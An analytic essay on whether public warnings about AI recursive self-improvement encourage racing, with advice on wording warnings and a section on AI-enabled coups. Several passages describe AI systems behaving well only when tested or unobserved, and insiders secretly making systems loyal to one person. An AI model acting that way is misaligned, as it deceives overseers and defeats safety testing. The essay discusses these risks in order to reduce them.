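In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans chose the problem and decided how to score it. Even so, a rival could learn from the experiment that AI can already do some research well, and roughly what that research costs.

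In Bostrom's terms, figures like these are closer to an idea hazard than an attention hazard, and they resemble Frisch and Peierls's calculation more than Einstein's letter. So the developers' warnings could be more dangerous than the old ones even if every reader already believes in recursive self-improvement.

The developers know that what they publish can help competitors. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thanked the company for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

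In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, sharing such figures is dangerous mainly when a small lead is nearly decisive. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may think a small lead is that important. A developer that learns from its rival's figures that it is three months behind would then have a strong reason to cut corners.

The figures are still worth publishing even if AI developers already know them. In September, Anthropic reported how much of its research AI was leading, how well people oversaw its AI agents and how it divided its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these figures as a way to give the public and governments a better view of AI development. A government would need information of this kind to check that a company had slowed down.

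Rivals would also have learned much of this information without a warning. A company selling shares has to tell investors about its business, and Anthropic disclosed in its filing that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code. According to Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also stated in the filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating its progress, which gives investors a reason to buy as well as a warning.

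### Builders who want to race anyway

Karnofsky's later view makes warnings seem less important to the builders than his story about the friend did. In a July 2025 interview, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many players do not believe in the risks, or might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of the most successful business in history. Many people imagine that every AI company would like to slow down and goes fast only to keep up with the rest, but he called this "not at all what's going on in AI". If Anthropic withdrew, he said, these other players would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to stay at the frontier.

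He then imagined that everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected this to slow AI development only slightly, mostly by reducing the number of talented people working on it, and thought the overall result would be bad.

If he is right, there is less to fear from warnings. Premise 4 of the asymmetric-audience argument needs ambitious actors who would have done something else if nobody had warned them, and people who want to race whatever they hear are not among them. But there is less to hope for as well, since a warning that cannot make such people race cannot make them stop either. In the earlier example of ten developers, if one of them is certain to go ahead, the chance of a race is 100%. Bringing in two more developers does not raise it, and making the other nine more careful does not lower it. (Both could still affect how fast the race goes and how safe the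 leading systems are.)

Warnings could still matter if they reach regulators, who can compel AI developers to act without persuading them that the danger is real. Karnofsky said in the same interview that he saw no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government policy playing an important role. The argument therefore depends more on how governments respond than on how entrepreneurs do, and governments may want to race too. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios.

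Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion. He works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in a company that critics accuse of driving the race. His view implies that the company does little harm by competing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, disagreed strongly enough to resign in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

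Events since the interview also count somewhat against Karnofsky. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all expressed support for a slowdown, and OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will be left behind, which is the coordination problem he denied. However, companies may lobby for something different from what they say in public. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Karnofsky also never claimed that all the players want to race. If even two or three well-funded ones do, agreement among the others would leave most of the problem unsolved.

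### People who do not believe it

The asymmetric-audience argument divides readers into those who want the power and those who fear the danger. It leaves out the many people who believe the warnings are wrong or dishonest. In *Hyster-AI*, published on 2 December, the journalist Eoin Higgins writes that fears of AI spiralling out of human control "aren't based in actual reality" and calls recursive self-improvement one of the latest subjects of panic.

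In *Hyster-AI*, Higgins (2026) grants that self-improvement is concerning on its face, because bad behaviour in one model could pass into more powerful ones. He also defines "doomers" as people who worry about AI's capabilities "past the point of rational fear". This makes doomers irrational by definition, so calling somebody a doomer does not show that the danger is small.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives a more useful reason for calm in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He points out that developers have used AI models for years to help write the code for the next generation. If that counts as recursive self-improvement, the process started long ago without an explosion. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the start of the process as an emergency, but a weaker one to the claim that the process has recently sped up, which is what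 Amodei says changed his mind.

Giansiracusa's doubts are about the speaker, Anthropic. The company benefits if investors believe its technology is immensely powerful, and its executives say so most vividly when they describe the danger. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was kinder in a post quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, where he saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

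Dismissing a warning can do harm when people dismiss only half of it. People who ignore the whole warning neither build AI nor campaign against it, but an investor who regards the talk of extinction as a sales pitch may still believe the claims about power, since a developer is well placed to know what its systems can do. Developers who warn while they keep building make this reading easier, because their conduct gives people a reason to doubt the danger even as their figures provide good evidence of the power. Yudkowsky's warnings had the opposite weakness, because he wasn't selling an AI system but knew less about what such systems could do.

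Repeating the message could also make officials and citizens who have not yet acted on it stop paying attention, if each warning that isn't followed by a disaster makes the next one less believable. The eleventh warning in the example would then add less than ten days of preparation, and might even reduce the total. About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, so there is little sign of this among the public so far.

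Distrust can also lead people to demand more regulation. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that someone other than Amodei should set the pace.

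## Can a warning be written so that it prompts caution?

If the weak version of the asymmetric-audience argument is right, people who warn about AI should look for wording that attracts fewer builders. Karnofsky gives detailed advice about this on Cold Takes. He would rather people didn't spread two kinds of messages in isolation: that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon, and that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how.

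He fears that both messages will make people want to build AI before somebody else does. The vague message about danger could also backfire later, because people who don't know why AI might be dangerous can't tell whether the danger has passed. A few reassuring results might persuade them to develop it as fast as possible.

One message Karnofsky prefers is that AI could turn on everyone, including the people who build it. Someone who believes this sees less to gain from being first. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have made the idea familiar, but this is partly a handicap because people tend to resist anything that sounds like science fiction. Karnofsky therefore wants people to explain how an AI system could end up with dangerous goals, which is much harder than convincing a listener that AI could be dangerous.

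Karnofsky also wants people to understand that evidence of safety can mislead. He worries that AI systems will cause some alarming incidents, developers will train them to behave better, the incidents will become rarer, and the public will decide that the problem is solved. But the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would notice. He compares them to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding it. This message seems particularly useful for ambitious readers such as OpenAI's founders, who knew about the danger but trusted their own group to handle it.

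Karnofsky broke his own first rule by writing a series of posts arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He explains in a footnote that he thought people needed to grasp this before they could do useful work on the risks. He took several precautions. He called the series "The Most Important Century" because he expected a timescale of a century to be less exciting to the people who worried him than to the people he wanted to attract. He raised the danger of AI with goals of its own in two posts before he discussed how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he ended with a post against being too eager to act. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject more carefully. He does not claim to have got all the trade-offs right.

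Some of these precautions also affect cautious readers. A post against being too eager to act might restrain an entrepreneur, but it could leave a worried teacher with nothing to do about the danger, and Witte's theory predicts that frightened people in that position will avoid the subject. The title would also be harder to justify now, because a writer who expects AI to build its own successors by 2028 can't honestly suggest that there is a century to think about it.

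### One warning, rewritten

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from autonomously building the next generation of AI. A newspaper might shorten a warning like this to one sentence:

> AI could be building its own successors within two years, and the consequences could be catastrophic.

An investor who reads this warning learns roughly when to expect the technology and what sort of company to fund. From the word "catastrophic" she learns that it will be powerful, but not that it could hurt her. A security official may assume the catastrophe would be a rival country getting it first. A teacher learns the same facts but can do little with them except worry or tell a friend.

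A version that followed Karnofsky's advice might read:

> AI companies want their systems to build their own successors. If people lost control of those successors, the companies' owners would be in as much danger as everyone else. Passing safety tests doesn't rule this out, because an AI system may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. You can ask your representative to support a law that lets independent inspectors check each company's safeguards before it hands this work to AI.

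The investor now has a reason to doubt that the winner of the race would benefit. This might change her mind if she had misunderstood the danger, like the friend in Karnofsky's story. It probably won't if she expects a rival to go ahead anyway, and she may decide that the winner should at least be somebody who has read the warning. The official learns that a country could win the race and still lose control. Karnofsky says other writers have tried to convince policymakers of this with the phrase "superiority is not synonymous with security". The teacher has a small task that she can finish in ten minutes.

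The new version is more than four times as long, and if a newspaper printed only its first sentence, readers would see something close to the original. It also leaves out the date, which makes it less exciting to investors. But a legislator needs to know how soon a law would have to take effect, so a version for a parliamentary committee should include the date.

Karnofsky addresses the problem of length by relying more on repeated conversations with people who already listen to you than on posts that might go viral. He wants listeners to understand the subject well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. This could work for ambitious actors, because there are few of them, but it is a slow way to reach voters.

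### Sober language

Amodei's advice is mostly about tone. He wants people to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He also wants them to admit that they may be wrong about how fast AI will advance and whether the dangers will appear. When they ask governments for rules, he wants them to ask for simple ones that impose no more burden than necessary.

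He bases this on what he thinks went wrong. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and demanded extreme actions without enough evidence to justify them. In his account, the issue then became politically polarised, and by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions while the danger was growing.

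Admitting uncertainty is good advice because it has little downside and protects the speaker if a forecast fails. Amodei's account of the history is less certain. The Trump administration had other reasons to favour AI development, and might have done so however politely people had warned it. Amodei also runs a company that benefits from light rules and that the extreme proposals would have shut down or held back. By September he was calling for developers to slow down. This doesn't quite contradict the essay, which allows that stronger evidence could justify much more significant action, but it means that what counts as extreme depends partly on when Amodei becomes convinced.

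Sober language can also excite the wrong readers. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to consider, as a national security adviser would, 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He intends this to be alarming, and his first question is whether the country would be hostile. But the same description gives a strong reason why a government might want such a country for itself.

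### Private warnings, experts and crowds

An adviser who briefs people privately can choose the audience, explain the danger at length, answer questions and leave out whatever would help a competitor. However, the people most worth briefing are often the ones with the means to build AI. Hassabis's conversation with Musk in 2012 and Altman's email to Musk in 2015 are two of the clearest cases of a warning drawing somebody into AI, and both were private. A private warning may also become public, as happened when Burnham read out parts of the AI Security Institute directors' letter.

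Secrecy also makes people suspicious. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community were that it was too insular and its arguments were too theoretical. Ngo said in the survey that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives, "especially when they tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

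Leicht, who would rather rely on experts than on a popular movement, admits a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution to it. Sherman would cross the gap by what he calls "side roads", starting with parents worried about their children and people who object to a nearby data centre. McCoy thinks these complaints and the fear of extinction both arise because a few executives and investors hold enormous power and answer to nobody. He also says talk of extinction won't get hundreds of people to a protest, but the turnout in London in November suggests he is too pessimistic.

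If the asymmetric-audience argument is right, Sherman's approach has an advantage that neither side mentions. A campaign about children or electricity bills doesn't tell investors that AI will soon be all-powerful, so it should attract very few builders. But it might produce laws that do nothing about AI systems building their successors. Leicht's experts could ask for exactly the right law, though they would have to ask officials who might prefer to race to develop AI.

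The case for going to the public is strongest if experts and officials have already made up their minds. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong essay from early 2025, makes this claim, drawing on research about changing public opinion. According to the essay, new information persuades people who know little about a subject, while people who know a lot respond better to a new way of looking at what they already know. One commenter disagreed, saying AI researchers change their views all the time as evidence comes in. Another pointed out that many ordinary workers have bosses who push them to use AI tools that don't work, so anyone who says AI is improving rapidly sounds to them like the deluded boss.

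The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory replied that in his group's research, the most effective messenger seemed to be a leading AI professor speaking through a trusted media outlet. If so, campaigners may not have to choose between experts and the public, though ambitious readers will still be in the audience.

### Too early or too late

A late warning leaves little time to prepare, but an early one can also fail. In 2023, after prominent experts' extinction warnings had gained political leaders' attention, some people who shared the concern feared that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the predicted catastrophe would not have happened by 2028, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would look silly. They would then be hardest to persuade just as the danger became serious. The suggested remedy was to say clearly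 that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might take decades.

Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would mistake the warnings for a false alarm. The answer was that an impressive product can also be useful and apparently harmless, and people who enjoy using it may conclude that the doomers tried to stop something wonderful.

Events have not followed either prediction exactly. The American government turned against talk of danger in early 2025, much sooner than the pessimists expected and before any forecast could fail. The American public stayed worried. The developers now forecast much shorter timelines, which makes the warnings of 2023 look less premature than they did at the time.

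The problem could return with today's warnings, because many of them give dates. If 2028 passes without AI building its own successor, the people who named that year will lose credibility, even if AI does so in 2030. A warning can avoid this by naming an event instead. For example, campaigners could ask for inspections to begin once AI leads half of a company's research, a request that would still make sense if reaching that point took ten years.

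Early warnings also reach ambitious people before they are saturated with them, and may be the public's first contact with the subject. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argues that a failed first attempt makes the next one harder, so it criticises small protests, which might teach people that only cranks worry about AI. A commenter replied that movements build up to large protests through small ones, and that the essay had no evidence of a backlash. A small start did not stop San Francisco's protests from growing for a few months, though the growth did not last.

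### Who would control the technology

Some warnings are about people using AI to take power, rather than AI escaping human control. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, studies how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. A head of state could replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order with robots that would not. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to one person. Recursive self-improvement would increase the danger because it could turn one developer's small lead into a very large one.

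Almost everyone would lose from such a seizure of power, including most people who are powerful now. In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that if everyone knows about the risk, "we can all kind of keep each other in check". A warning about this risk therefore gives ambitious people a selfish reason to support restraints, as long as the restraints also bind their rivals.

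A person who fears that a rival will control AI may respond by trying to control it first. OpenAI's founders did much the same when they decided that Google should not be the one to build it. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar warns that publicising how small groups could take power might give power-seeking people ideas, or start a scramble in which people grab power because they believe everyone else is about to. She recommends less adversarial language and work that power-seeking people would find hard to misuse. An audit that checks an AI system for hidden loyalties is harder to misuse than a detailed account of how a coup would work. For now, she thinks most people should keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly.

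Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that raising awareness of the subject is not "unambiguously good". His reason was that it could become politically polarised, not that a warning would show people what they could gain. He advised against pointing at individuals and suggested arguing for transparency on its other merits. In the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said the word "coups" can sound extreme and accusing. He often prefers "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it.

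Davidson's other comments in the 80,000 Hours interview suggest that advertising the possibility of a coup may be a smaller problem than Hadshar fears. He thinks a takeover of the United States is more likely to come from an executive who keeps increasing his own influence, one defensible step at a time, until an AI adviser offers him a plan for the last step. He doesn't expect anybody to start plotting one today. He also thinks people seldom contemplate a coup that can't succeed, and that more of them would once AI gave them a chance. If he is right, AI will create the temptation whether or not anybody warns about it, though a published plan could still help someone act sooner. He and Hadshar evidently thought the risk worth taking, since they and Lukas Finnveden wrote a report subtitled *How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*.

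### Honesty and evidence

Choosing words for their effect on particular readers can become manipulative. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* reluctantly suggests that campaigners could appeal to ambitious insiders by presenting today's AI development as a "low-status sucker's game" and offering them other routes to power, such as enhancing human intelligence. The author believes the current approach will get everyone killed, so the message would be sincere. But it would appeal to the listener's vanity, and it might move an ambitious person from one dangerous technology to another.

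A fair test is whether the message would still work if the audience knew why the speaker had chosen it. Karnofsky passes because he published his reasons for the title, and a reader who learns them has no cause to feel cheated. Davidson's advice to argue for transparency on other grounds is probably acceptable, since those grounds are real. Someone who organised neighbours against a data centre mainly to delay an intelligence explosion, without telling them so, would fail. If the neighbours found out, they would be right to feel used, and the companies would publicise the deception.

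It is also unclear whether better wording works on the people it most needs to reach. Karnofsky relies on his own observations, and Amodei on his reading of recent politics. Wilson, Johanna and Trippenbach's team tested messages on members of the public, but no published experiment seems to have tested such messages on people able to build, fund or command advanced AI.

Researchers could test this by showing engineers either the usual warning or one rewritten to prompt caution, then offering links to jobs building AI and jobs making it safer, and counting the clicks. If 2% of those who read the usual warning clicked on the building jobs, and 1% of those who read the rewritten one did, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit that many engineers, but they could not find enough billionaires or heads of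 government to run the same test on them.
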